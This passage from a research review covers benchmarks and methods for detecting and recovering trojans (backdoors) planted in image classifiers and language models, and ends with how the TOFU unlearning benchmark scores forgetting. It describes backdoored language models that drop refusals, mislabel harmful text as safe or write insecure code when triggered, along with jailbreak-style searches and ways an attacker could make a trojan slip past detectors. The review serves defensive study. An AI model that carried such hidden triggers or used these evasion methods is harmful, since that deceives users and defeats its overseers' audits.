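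In the competition, the winning entry for the smaller model had a REASR of 0.987 but a recall of 0.167, which is no better than guessing. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because some words match by chance. Straznickas and colleagues, who won that track, report that they got the model to produce every target and that no team identified the planted triggers.

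Nearly everyone's recall was at chance level, so the ranking depended mostly on REASR. Competitors also adapted to the scoring rule. One team found many strings that worked for a target, then filtered out those that closely resembled each other before choosing the 20 to submit. This makes a chance overlap with a planted trigger more likely, but it doesn't help identify the trigger.

### Why the search found other triggers

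The leading teams used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that swaps single tokens in a candidate string and keeps the swaps that make a chosen output more likely. It stops at strings that no single swap would improve. GCG should therefore return a planted trigger only if the trigger is one of these strings and the search happens to reach it instead of another.

Straznickas and colleagues tested the first condition by starting the search at the planted triggers to see whether it stayed there. It stayed at about 33% of them in the final version of the smaller model, which the organisers had trained specifically to resist standard searches, and at 5.5% in an earlier practice version. For most planted triggers, then, a slightly different string worked better than the planted one. Searches with modified objectives, designed to favour the planted triggers, also failed.

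These other strings are *unintended triggers*, which produce the target although nobody trained the model to respond to them. Some may be side effects of planting the trojan. Others may have little to do with it, since forcing a model to output a given token sequence is a common attack on models that have no trojan. A REASR near 1 is therefore weak evidence even that a model is trojaned. An investigator would have to run the same search on a clean copy and show that the target was harder to produce there.

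Whether finding an unintended trigger counts as a failure depends on what the investigator needs. If the investigator worries that anyone could make the model print a dangerous command, a gibberish string that does this is a real finding. It doesn't help an investigator who wants to screen incoming text for the attacker's phrase, because a filter built from the gibberish would still let that phrase through.

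One observation suggests that the planted triggers do leave a common trace. Straznickas and colleagues found that a search for one target's trigger finished much sooner, sometimes after one to three steps, if it started from a known trigger for a completely unrelated target. They don't know why. They also point out that competitors had the exact list of bad outputs, some of the triggers, and the original model from before the planting. A buyer who suspects a trojan in a model may have none of this help.

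### Asking people to recognise the trigger

A search that returns gibberish or visual noise tells its user little about the trigger the attacker chose. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore built a benchmark that evaluates interpretability tools by whether they help people recognize a planted trigger. They reasoned that a tool that shows what a network has learned should help a person discover such a trigger.

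They planted 12 trojans in a single ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, by fine-tuning it on altered training data. There were three types:

- Patch trojans respond to a small picture pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face that turns any image into a "bullfrog". The builders pasted each patch into 1 in 3,000 training images and blurred its edges, so that the network would not simply learn to react to sharp borders.
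- Style trojans respond when the whole photograph takes on a texture, such as jaguar fur or wood grain.
- Natural-feature trojans respond to an ordinary object that happens to be in the picture. The builders added nothing to these images. They used an object detector to find photographs containing, say, a fork, and relabelled some of them as "cicada".

Casper and colleagues think the natural-feature trojans may be the most realistic of the three, because networks also learn similar associations in normal training (forks with food, for example).

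Each tool produced ten images for every trojan. A group of 100 people saw them and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. With the best of the nine tools, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average. If those who did not recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of people recognised it.

Casper and colleagues separately tested 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's decision. The test images already contained the trigger patch, an advantage a real investigator would not have. Most of the tools still struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector.

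The benchmark became a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The competition used the same network, and its organisers revealed that the network contained four more natural-feature trojans, making 16 trojans in all. They had kept the triggers for these four secret. The table combines the attack success rates and the findings on recognition from *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024).

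| Type of trigger | Trojans | Attack success rate | Could people recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4 | 92% to 98% | Yes, all four, with several tools |
| Style | 4 | 82% to 100% | Still elusive |
| Natural feature | 8 (4 secret) | 17.6% to 42.8% | Yes, all the public ones, with several tools |

How reliably a trigger works evidently doesn't determine how easily people recognise it. The elephant-skin style worked on every test image but was hard to recognise, while people could identify a fork that worked on fewer than one image in three. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may not be able to show a style, or that the styles may be too hard for survey participants to interpret. The survey format complicates the comparison a little, because people chose among written descriptions for the natural features and among reference pictures for the other two types of trigger.

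A modified version of one of the 2023 tools set a new record on the 12 public trojans. It trains an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. The four secret trojans were harder in one respect, because entrants had to name the trigger themselves instead of choosing from a set of options. Five entries made 20 guesses, and 15 were right.

Two entries identified all four secret triggers: the record-setting generator and TextCAVs, which ranks a list of words by how sensitive the network is to each concept. Both compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which helps to separate the planted association from everything else the network has learned about a class. Without that comparison, a method may report an ordinary association instead. For example, the secret trigger for the class "punching bag" was a potted plant, but an entry that used a different tool guessed "boxing gloves",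 which the network may well associate with punching bags even without a trojan.

Casper and colleagues (2023) caution that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding faults in a real system. They add that a tool's failure on 12 trojans with one survey design isn't strong evidence that the tool is useless. The benchmark also covers only triggers that people can see and name, which an attacker has no reason to choose.

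### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) returns to language models but gives the defender less information. The defender can inspect the model's weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data, no clean copy of the model for comparison and no information about the trigger, including whether one exists.

The benchmark, which dates from July 2026, consists of roughly 800 trojaned models. The builders made them from six public language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and planted trojans with four objectives:

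- The model stops refusing harmful requests.
- A model that serves as a safety filter labels harmful messages "safe".
- The model answers in a strongly negative tone.
- The model is negative about one named person and otherwise normal.

For the first three objectives, the trigger may be the token "pls", a phrase stating that the year is 2027, any of several expressions for Joe Biden, or a request written in Gen-Z slang. The last objective has no inserted trigger, because the behaviour appears whenever the conversation turns to the target person. For most models, Hughes and colleagues poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning examples, well below the 25% used in a 2024 contest on five Llama-2 chatbots. The contest's organisers chose 25% to make sure that the trojans were strong, according to *Competition Report* (2024). For every configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean control on the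 same material without the poisoned examples.

They evaluated four ways of eliciting the trojan. Three use gradients to optimise a prompt, as the 2023 competitors did, and include GCG and a variant that aims directly at the behaviour of concern. The fourth is a token look-up, which needs no gradients:

1. Assemble about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and add the planted trigger.
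2. Insert each candidate into about 150 prompts, at the position where the trigger appeared in training.
3. Measure how often the unwanted behaviour appears, and rank the candidates by this attack success rate.

The optimisation methods never recovered a planted trigger. Instead they found general-purpose jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a trojan. The look-up ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, objective and trigger type, and among the top three in 17.

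#### Why the look-up did better

The builders included the trigger in the look-up's list of candidates and tried it in the right position, a large advantage that a real defender would lack. The look-up could therefore fail only by ranking the trigger too low, while GCG had to construct the trigger from scratch.

This matters less when the trigger is a single token, because a defender could test the whole vocabulary. That would take several times as long but would be certain to include the trigger. Searching exhaustively for phrases is much harder. The look-up already needs 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million model responses per trojan. Trying every ordered pair of those 24,000 tokens would take about 86 billion, and the phrase about the year is longer than two tokens.

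In this test, GCG optimised a five-token suffix to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and many suffixes do that. The look-up instead measures the behaviour itself on many prompts and does not depend on a gradient leading towards the trigger. A well-made trojan reacts to little besides its trigger, so the model's responses to similar strings may not help a search find it.

#### False triggers

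Ranking the planted trigger highly means little if most other candidates also work. In one version of Qwen3-4B that served as a safety filter, 97% of the random tokens changed the verdict to "safe". The planted trigger ranked first, but a defender who didn't know the answer could not have picked it out. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with a trojan meant to prevent refusals, the trigger had an attack success rate of 97%, while the median for the other candidates was 53%. The planted trigger ranked only 23rd in one OLMo-3-7B model and 345th in one Qwen3-4B model.

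Hughes and colleagues say that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the trojan is effective. That is true only if "effective" means clearly stronger than the background of false triggers. They still find the failures useful, since a model that almost any token can jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That would be a reason not to deploy the model, though it doesn't show what the attacker planted.

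Some apparent false triggers work because the trojan has spread to phrases related to the planted ones. After training on expressions for Joe Biden, a Llama-3.1-8B model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success rates of up to 97%. A score based on overlap with the planted phrases would count these names as misses, but they are nearly as useful to a defender as the original trigger because they show that it involves prominent American politicians.

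To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how a candidate affects the link between the model's behaviour and its weights. Take refusal as the example. They first compute a number B, which measures how strongly a prompt activates the model's internal direction for refusal. They then take the second derivative of B with respect to the weights and the input, which captures how a small change in the input alters each weight's influence on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures how strong this effect can get. The suppression ratio of a candidate *c* is

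ρ(*c*) = σ₁(prompt with *c*) / σ₁(prompt without *c*)

A trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls and the ratio is low. The politicians' names, for example, lowered the ratio to between 0.14 and 0.22. Most jailbreak-like tokens lower it less. When Hughes and colleagues kept only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80, they removed most of the false triggers with high attack success and lost almost none of the planted ones. But they had originally set the cut-off at 0.70, so the filter still needs to be tested on models that were not used to choose the cut-off.

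#### Trojans that did not take hold

Some of the look-up's failures come from weak trojans in the benchmark. Hughes and colleagues report the strongest trojan for each pairing of objective and base model, and in 3 of the 24 pairings its attack success rate is 15% or lower. The negative tone, for example, appeared on only 5% of triggered prompts in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B. The planted trigger has hardly any effect in such models, so a method that ranks candidates by their effect can't be expected to rank it highly. Comparisons of recovery rates should therefore exclude these models.

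The objective about a named person is difficult for the opposite reason. It worked on 55% to 100% of relevant prompts, depending on the model. But a defender can find it only by asking about the right person, and Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest attack in their benchmark.

### The Jane Street puzzle models

In all these benchmarks, the builders eventually publish the triggers or use them to compute a score. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released a harder kind of test, with three large language models that had hidden triggers and a smaller warm-up model. It did not provide a list of targets. Participants could send prompts to the three models and look at their activations through an online interface.

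*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a participant's write-up, relays the firm's update on the results. About 15 people solved the warm-up, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. The model responded by spelling out the golden ratio in English. It often did this at any mention of pi, a broader trigger than the firm had intended. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the first of the three large models. Its trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules, and the model replied with the next state of the board. Nobody fully identified the trojans in the other two, and the update does not include their triggers.

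The write-up also describes a convincing false trigger. When the participant asked the first model for a function that checks a login, the model normally wrote one that compared scrambled (hashed) passwords. When the system prompt read "Current year: 2025.", it wrote one that compared plain-text passwords, which is less safe. The change was repeatable, and it disappeared when the participant removed the colon or moved the sentence into the user's message. It resembled the year-dependent trojans in published research but had nothing to do with the Game of Life. The participant ruled out a promising candidate for the second model more quickly, because the same prompt also worked on the first.

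A claimed solution is hard to check when the answer is unpublished. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) announced in March that he had solved all three models, but Jane Street later counted no full solutions for two of them. Outsiders cannot compare his triggers with the real ones until the firm discloses them.

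## Whether planted trojans resemble weaknesses that arise by themselves

Several of the searches for planted triggers found strings that nobody had planted, and some of those strings might have worked just as well on a model without a trojan. Similarly, some of a detector's false alarms could be responses to trojan-like weaknesses in clean models. On trojaned models, a detector may respond to traces of the testers' planting method that another attacker's trojan would not leave.

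TrojAI's test teams looked into both problems, using models from their own rounds and some that they had left out of them.

### Clean models that most detectors flagged

The testers used false alarms to look for natural vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that act like trojans but arise in ordinary training. For each of the first twelve rounds, they took every team's best detector and counted how many called each clean model trojaned. If at least half did, the model became a candidate. Reese and colleagues report that in most rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were candidates. Round 5, on text classifiers, had the most, with 36 out of 252.

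The testers then checked whether the candidates' training settings were unusual. For each setting, they compared the candidates with 10,000 same-sized random groups of models and flagged the setting if the candidates stood out more than 95% of those groups did. In round 4, the only setting flagged among the ones they had chosen was the strength of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to mislead it. Most of the candidates had the strongest version. In round 5, the same setting was flagged again, along with the training data, because half of the candidates had been trained on grocery reviews, one of the 11 available datasets.

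About one in twenty irrelevant settings will pass a 95% threshold by chance, so the round 4 result alone would be weak evidence. Its repetition in round 5 makes it more convincing, but the pattern did not hold in every round, and many clean models with similar settings caused no trouble.

These comparisons also don't show that the candidates have any exploitable weakness. The models may have learned a shortcut from the grocery reviews, or the reviews may just differ from the other datasets in ways that confuse detectors. Adversarial training was also associated with how well detectors did on trojaned models. If it makes every model harder to classify, that would explain the false alarms without any hidden weakness.

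### Searching street-sign models for natural triggers

A more direct test is to search a clean model for a pattern that works as a trigger. The testers did this with the street-sign classifiers of round 11. For each model, they optimised a patch to make the model misread signs and give the same wrong answer across different images, as a planted trigger would.

The testers tried three patch sizes in two positions, on the sign and in a corner of the background. Only the smallest patch on the sign, which covered 5% to 15% of it, matched the coloured polygons that TrojAI used as triggers. They ran each search five times from different random starting points, picking a class of sign at random each time.

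Large patches consistently fooled both clean and trojaned models. A background patch 48 pixels wide, in a 256-by-256-pixel image, did so because it was big enough for the model to treat it as the main sign. A 16-pixel background patch typically worked on less than 20% of images. Attack success rates were broadly similar for clean and trojaned models, except that some small and medium patches on the sign reached much higher rates only on trojaned models.

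Many of the small patches that worked on more than 80% of images were rediscoveries of a planted trigger. For classes of sign with a planted trigger, 73% of the patches led to that trigger's target class, while for classes without one, only 18% led to the target class of any trigger in the model. Most of the rediscoveries also looked like the original triggers.

The testers then removed every patch that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger. After that, clean and trojaned models looked alike. The planted triggers worked almost every time, but Reese and colleagues conclude that no remaining patch of the matching size and position worked on more than 80% of images.

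The 80% limit is somewhat uncertain. The sentence that states it seems to lack a "not", because it literally describes the patches that do share a class with a trigger. Even with that correction, the numbers don't quite agree. If 82% of the strong patches from classes without a trigger led to a class that no trigger targets, those patches should have remained after the removal and exceeded the limit. Perhaps the percentages also include weaker patches. The comparison with clean models is safer, since only trojaned models showed the very high rates.

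The pattern inside the patch also mattered, so the patches did more than cover part of the sign. When the testers replaced the pattern with random noise or an unfamiliar sign, the small patches on the sign almost never worked on more than 10% of images. A plain black patch sometimes did better, but the optimised pattern always did best.

### A difference of kind or of strength

Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack" and that natural vulnerabilities do not seem to have distorted TrojAI's scores. Yet they write in their executive summary that natural trojans blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. The patch experiment supports their conclusion only for the kind of trojan that TrojAI planted.

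Much of the gap in strength exists because the testers engineered TrojAI's triggers to work almost every time. Other planted trojans are far weaker. The natural-feature trojans of Casper and colleagues, which respond to ordinary objects such as a fork, each worked on fewer than half of the test images. A success rate near 100% therefore distinguishes TrojAI's triggers from natural vulnerabilities, but it would not distinguish these weaker trojans.

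The search was also too brief to find a model's worst weakness, since the testers made only five attempts on randomly chosen classes. An attacker could pick the most promising class and keep searching, so the testers' best result of 80% may be well below what is possible.

The choice of round also limits what the experiment can show about false alarms. In round 11, only one of the 108 clean models drew a false alarm from most detectors, so there were almost no shared false alarms for natural vulnerabilities to explain. The experiment shows that clean street-sign models have moderate weaknesses and that these rarely triggered the best detectors. It can't explain the 36 candidates in round 5, because the testers did not run a comparable search on text models.

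Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched ordinary models downloaded from the internet for natural counterparts to the known types of planted trojan. They found counterparts for most types, and scanners built for planted trojans missed most of the natural ones. They argue that natural trojans are just as dangerous, since an attacker can exploit either kind. These findings are less reassuring than TrojAI's, but the two studies do not necessarily conflict. TrojAI's testers counted only small patches shaped like their own triggers, whereas Tao and colleagues allowed many kinds of change to the image, which gives a clean model more ways to fail.

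### Shortcuts in ordinary data

Natural weaknesses can also come from objects that happen to appear together. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies aerial photographs and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. It may classify a military base that has a pitch as a school, so someone who wanted to hide a base could build a pitch there. The pitch works as a trigger even though nobody has tampered with the model.

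Wenger and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, searched public image collections for everyday objects that often appear alongside other objects. An attacker can use such an object as a trigger by relabelling images, as Casper and colleagues did with the fork. This shows that a planted trojan can use the same kinds of objects as a natural shortcut, which makes the two harder to tell apart by looking at the trigger. It doesn't show that clean models already have the weakness, because an attacker has to relabel the images first.

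TrojAI's testers made a start on measuring shortcuts in a clean model. They took a classifier of satellite images with 67% accuracy and checked whether its errors depended on things that should not matter, such as the time of day or the cloud cover. For one type of facility, they split the images into two groups, for example those taken between 8 and 9 o'clock and all others, and computed

S = (p − p′) / √[p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

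where p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and p\* is the error rate of both groups together. For military facilities, that hour gave a score of −14.3, which is far too large to be chance.

But the score grows with the number of images, so even a modest weakness can produce a large score. With 20,000 images in each group, error rates of 30% and 35% would already give a score of about −11. The testers also tried many time windows and reported the most extreme one. And they assumed that the attributes are independent, which is doubtful for cloud cover and month, for instance.

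They proposed to check whether false alarms are more common for models with higher scores, but left this for future work, so the link between natural vulnerabilities and false alarms remains a hypothesis. There is even less evidence about language models. The report's chapter on natural trojans in language models analyses only planted ones, by measuring how much attention the models give to the trigger word.

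### Trojans that work only some of the time

The other problem is that detectors may respond to how a trojan was planted rather than to the trojan itself. TrojAI excluded trojaned models with unreliable triggers, so its published scores are little evidence of how well detectors find weak trojans. An attacker might still accept a weak trojan, because a trigger that works one time in five is useful to someone who can try it repeatedly. Weak trojans also need fewer poisoned examples. The testers therefore ran existing detectors on models they had rejected for unreliable triggers.

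Round 15 used question-answering models, and a model could enter only if its trojan scored above 0.75 on triggered questions. The testers ran every submission on a set of rejected models, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4, together with the round's clean models. The median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

In Round 19, by contrast, which used large language models, four teams had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the official test set. Their scores fell by varying amounts on a set with 12 low-success models, in the worst case to about 0.5, the level of random guessing. These models had been rejected from the round because their triggers didn't work more than 95% of the time, so their success rates may still have been high.

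Twelve models are too few to measure the drops precisely. If the testers compared them with about six clean models, roughly the number in the official test set, the score of a detector that guesses at random would have a standard error of about 0.15. A fall from 1.00 to 0.5 is too large for sampling error to explain, but smaller differences between the four detectors could be noise.

Reese and colleagues take the small drop in detection in round 15 as a sign that the detectors had not become too specialised in strong trojans. A less favourable explanation is that some detectors picked up changes that poisoned training leaves in a model's weights whether or not the trojan works. Two of the successful methods in that round classified models by their weights, so they could have detected these changes even when the trojan mostly failed. Those detections would still be correct, but they would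 depend on the training procedure, and a different procedure might not leave the same changes.

### How intensely the model trained on poisoned data

A trojan's success rate depends partly on how intensively the attacker trains it into the model, meaning the number of poisoned examples, the size of the training steps and the length of training. Yan and colleagues (2024) varied this intensity in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. Existing detectors did well on trojans planted with the usual settings, but much worse when training on the poisoned data was either gentler or more aggressive than usual.

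Trojans were harder to detect when they were planted either more faintly or more thoroughly than usual. A faint trojan should be harder to find, but if detectors responded to the trojan itself, a more thoroughly planted one should be at least as easy to find as the standard one. The result suggests that the detectors, or the settings their developers chose, fit the middle range of training intensity that benchmark builders usually use. An attacker has no reason to stay in that range, and can change the training intensity without inventing a new kind of trojan.

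### Where the target text appears in training

Another detail of the recipe made a large difference when TrojAI's testers studied trojans from inside the model. They used 40 of the 209 language models that they had trained for round 19, and tried to predict from a model's activations whether its trojan was about to fire. Their tool was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers there is:

1. Collect the activations at the last token of inputs on which the trojan fires, and average them.
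2. Do the same for inputs on which it does not fire.
3. Subtract the second average from the first, which gives a direction *w*.
4. Score a new input with activations *h* by the dot product *w · h*. A higher score means that the trojan is more likely to fire.

A probe could score well just by recognising the last word of the trigger, so in one version of the test, the testers ended the clean inputs with that word too. They fitted a probe after every layer and kept the best result for each trojan. The average ROC-AUC was 0.935 and the median 0.993. For almost all trojans, the probes stopped improving after the fourth layer, so the signal appears early in the network.

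The ROC-AUC averaged 0.998 in models where the testers had trained the target text to follow the trigger immediately, and 0.865 in models where the target could appear anywhere after the trigger. No other training setting had nearly as strong an effect. Attack success rate, which measures how often a trojan worked, had a correlation of 0.82 with ROC-AUC, but most of this came from the placement of the target. The correlation was only 0.48 among models with immediate targets and −0.20 among those with randomly placed ones.

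A plausible reason is that the activations at the trigger's last token have to encode the first word of the target if the target comes right after the trigger, but not if it may come later. The scoring may add to the gap. The testers counted a trojan as having fired if the target appeared within the next 50 tokens, and with random placement that depends partly on luck, which no probe can predict.

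These probes can't replace a detector, because training them requires the trigger and they classify inputs rather than models. But the result is a reason to be cautious about trojans with a fixed target immediately after the trigger. Such trojans are easy to build and score, but they were also the easiest for the probes to recognise.

### Whether different trojans share a mechanism

If all trojans relied on the same internal mechanism, the way a benchmark plants them would matter less, because a method that found the mechanism in the benchmark's models would find it in others too. TrojAI's testers looked for signs of such a mechanism with sparse autoencoders. They compared a clean question-answering model with one whose trojan was triggered by the word "playfully", and checked which latents were active on neutral words, such as years and city names. In several layers, the trigger seemed to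 change the active latents more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. But the same happened with "talkative", a harmless control word, so they could not attribute the change to the trojan.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues had more success in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its trojaned version, and looked for the latents whose activity differed most. They did this for three trojans in Qwen3-8B: one that removes refusals, one that prints "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one that locks the model behind a password. Five latents ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three trojans.

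They then tested the five latents on four other trojans by changing the model's activations along each latent's direction. Pushing against the direction should stop the trojan, and pushing along it should produce the trojan's behaviour without the trigger. Intervening on one latent reduced the success rate of a sentiment trojan by 96%, and of a trojan that gives unsafe advice to users in a certain country by 79%. This is better evidence than a difference in activity, because the intervention changes what the model does.

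Mahmoud and colleagues planted the sentiment trojan in two ways, which directly tests whether the planting method matters. With fine-tuning, the best latent for stopping the trojan reduced its success rate by 96%, and the best latent for producing it worked on 91% of clean prompts. With direct weight editing, the corresponding figures were 42% and 30%. So the mechanism depends heavily on how the trojan was planted, not only on its behaviour.

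Calling the five latents "shared" is also loose, because none of them suppressed all seven trojans. The one that completely stopped a trojan that makes the model refuse harmless requests had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment trojan. A latent that only pushes the model away from its usual answers could interfere with several trojans without being part of any of them.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained language models to ignore one trojan's trigger and measured whether the other trojans in the same model still worked. They used six models, each with up to eight trojans that made the model switch to French or German, change its tone, write in capitals or lower case, or print a fixed sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German trojan or either of the two letter-case trojans also suppressed the French one. Training on ordinary text alone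 did not suppress it.

The exceptions were the trojans that produce a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They mostly survived the removal of the others, with success rates near 100%. Bouger and colleagues suspect that producing a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than changing behaviour does. If so, results from benchmarks such as TrojAI's round 19, whose trojans produce a fixed text, may not carry over to trojans that change behaviour.

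Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant a trojan and then remove it, hoping to remove an attacker's unknown trojan as well. But most of the trojans in their experiments came from the same team and training run, and all of those had triggers of three unusual words. An attacker's trojan may have less in common with the defender's than these trojans had with each other. One family of models had language-switching trojans that its developers had planted during pretraining. These are a partial check on this concern, and Bouger and colleagues report effects across training stages.

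A third proposal is that one trojan makes the next easier to plant. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) feeds a suspect model examples of a new trojan and flags the model if its initial error on them is clearly lower than a clean model's. The test needs a clean baseline model, which a buyer may not have. It could also flag a model that contains only a harmless watermark, a secret phrase with a fixed reply that some developers add to prove ownership. The paper notes that such watermarks work in the same way as trojans.

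### Telling the trojan apart from the fine-tuning

Someone who has the original model can compare it with the suspect model, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. The comparison reveals everything that fine-tuning changed, and the trojan may be only part of that. A good control is a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. TrojAI had included clean models whose training data contained the trigger with correct labels. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) applied the idea to methods that compare two models.

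One study planted five trojans in Qwen3.5-4B and tested several methods that turn the difference between the original and trojaned models into a ranked list of words. If a trojan makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. The study chose the words to look for in advance for each trojan, so their ranks can be used to compare methods but don't show that an auditor, who wouldn't know which words to look for, would notice them.

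Without the controls, two results would have been mistaken for detections. In one case, the trojan made the model comply with harmful requests, and a method based on the weights put refusal words such as "sorry" or "illegal" at the top of its list. But when Petrowitsch and colleagues had planted this trojan with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only small matrices added to the original weights, these words ranked just as high in the control. The method had detected that training affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

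The other case concerned a method for finding the trigger itself, by examining which tokens the changed weights respond to most. For three of the five trojans, it ranked part of the trigger first or second. But it also ranked the trigger high in the controls, where the trigger did nothing, so a user would have to test each candidate to see whether it changes the model's answers. On the whale trojans, the methods did not rank whale words high for the control, so their success there did not come from having seen the prompts.

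Petrowitsch and colleagues also changed how they planted a whale trojan while keeping its behaviour. In one version, they penalised the model during training for giving whale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. In another, they reordered and rescaled the network's internal units, which changes the weights but none of its outputs. In a third, they trained only the weights that read from the network's main stream of activations, not those that write to it.

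The table shows the best rank of any whale word among 72,558 candidates. The weight comparison examines the directions that the changed weights write and estimates what the later layers do with them. The output comparison, called Diff Mining, counts the words that the suspect model favours more than the original does on ordinary text.

| Version of the whale trojan | Weight comparison | Output comparison |
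|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 |
| Whale words penalised without the trigger | 1 | 8,582 |
| Internal units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 1 |
| Only reading weights trained | 261 | 1 |

Both methods work perfectly on the standard trojan. Each then fails on a version that behaves the same way when triggered, because the attacker has removed the side effect the method relied on. The penalty assumes the attacker knows which words the auditor will look for, so other words connected with whales might still reveal the trojan. Running both methods would have caught all four versions, but an attacker could try to combine the changes.

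The standard trojans may also be easier than real ones. Trojan examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, but an attacker might hide a few poisoned examples in a large, useful dataset. The largest changes in the weights would then probably reflect the useful examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the methods get worse as the poisoned share shrinks, and they trained each model only once.

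### Trojans that no efficient test can find

Every trojan discussed so far leaves some trace that a suitable method can find. But under the cryptographic assumptions of Goldwasser and colleagues, no efficient test can tell a model containing one of their undetectable trojans from an honestly trained one.

Suppose an efficient detector flags 5% of honestly trained models of this kind. It must also flag about 5% of the trojaned ones, because if it flagged noticeably more, it could efficiently tell the two apart, which the proof rules out. Its ROC-AUC on a mix of the two is therefore about 0.5. This holds for every efficient detector, including one that scored 1.00 on all of TrojAI's rounds.

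A benchmark score is an average over the trojans that its builders planted. It can support predictions about trojans planted in similar ways, but it can't put a lower limit on the detection rate for all possible trojans, because some may be undetectable. Adding more models or trigger types doesn't change this, because the builders can only test detectors on trojans they have thought of, and on some of these any detector would score 0.5.

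Trojan detection can still be useful despite the proof. The strongest result, which holds even when the tester can see the weights, covers simple models in which training adjusts only the last layer on top of random features, and the attacker tampers with the randomness. For other models, Goldwasser and colleagues prove only that a tester who can run the model but not see its weights cannot find an input on which the trojaned and original versions differ. Someone who can inspect the weights of a large language model may still find a trojan of that kind. The proof also applies only to trojans built with the cryptographic construction, so it doesn't cover those planted by poisoning training data in the usual way.

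## Scoring the removal of invented facts

Trojan benchmarks hide the planted structure and score methods on whether they find it. In unlearning, the method gets a list of facts to remove, and the benchmark's builders have to decide whether those facts are gone. TOFU, the benchmark with the 200 invented authors, does this by comparing the model that went through unlearning with a retain model that never saw the facts.

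### Inventing the authors

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each invented author, 4,000 in all. In a trial batch of 50 authors, most had birth years between 1970 and 1980, very often 1975, and most book titles contained words like "echoes", "whispers" or "tides". Another language model with similar tendencies could guess some of these answers without having learned them. For the final dataset, they therefore fixed attributes such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and the parents' occupations in advance, and seeded the book titles with words from real ones.

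They then fine-tuned two public models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. To check that the models had learned the facts, they used ROUGE-L recall, which is roughly the share of the reference answer's words that the model's answer contains in the same order. Llama-2's score rose from 0.36 before fine-tuning to 0.98 after. The model knew none of the facts at first, so answers can evidently earn a lot of ROUGE credit by repeating the question's wording.

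The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. For each size, the builders fine-tuned a retain model on the remaining authors. The unlearning method starts from the model fine-tuned on all 200 authors. The method's computation may grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, which rules out retraining.

### The truth ratio

A model may stop giving an answer while still finding it more likely than the alternatives. TOFU looks for this by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to right and wrong answers to a question *q*:

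R = [(1/5) × Σ P(âᵢ | q)^(1/|âᵢ|)] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

Here ã is a paraphrase of the correct answer, â₁ to â₅ are five wrong answers in the same style, and |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so long answers don't score lower just for being long. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data.

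One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The correct paraphrase ends in "Historical Fiction", and one of the wrong answers ends in "Romance". To use invented numbers, suppose the model trained on all the authors gives the correct paraphrase a probability of 0.80 per token, and gives the five wrong answers 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12. The wrong answers average 0.16, so the truth ratio is 0.16/0.80 = 0.20. A retain model, which was not trained on facts about her, might give 0.50 both to the correct answer and, on average, to the wrong ones, for a ratio of 1.

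Training the first model against the correct answer could push that answer's probability down to 0.04 while the wrong answers stay at an average of 0.16, which makes the ratio 4. The model then gives "Historical Fiction" such a low probability that someone who saw its probabilities could work out the fact. The aim is therefore to match the retain model's ratio, and a higher ratio isn't necessarily better.

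### Forget quality

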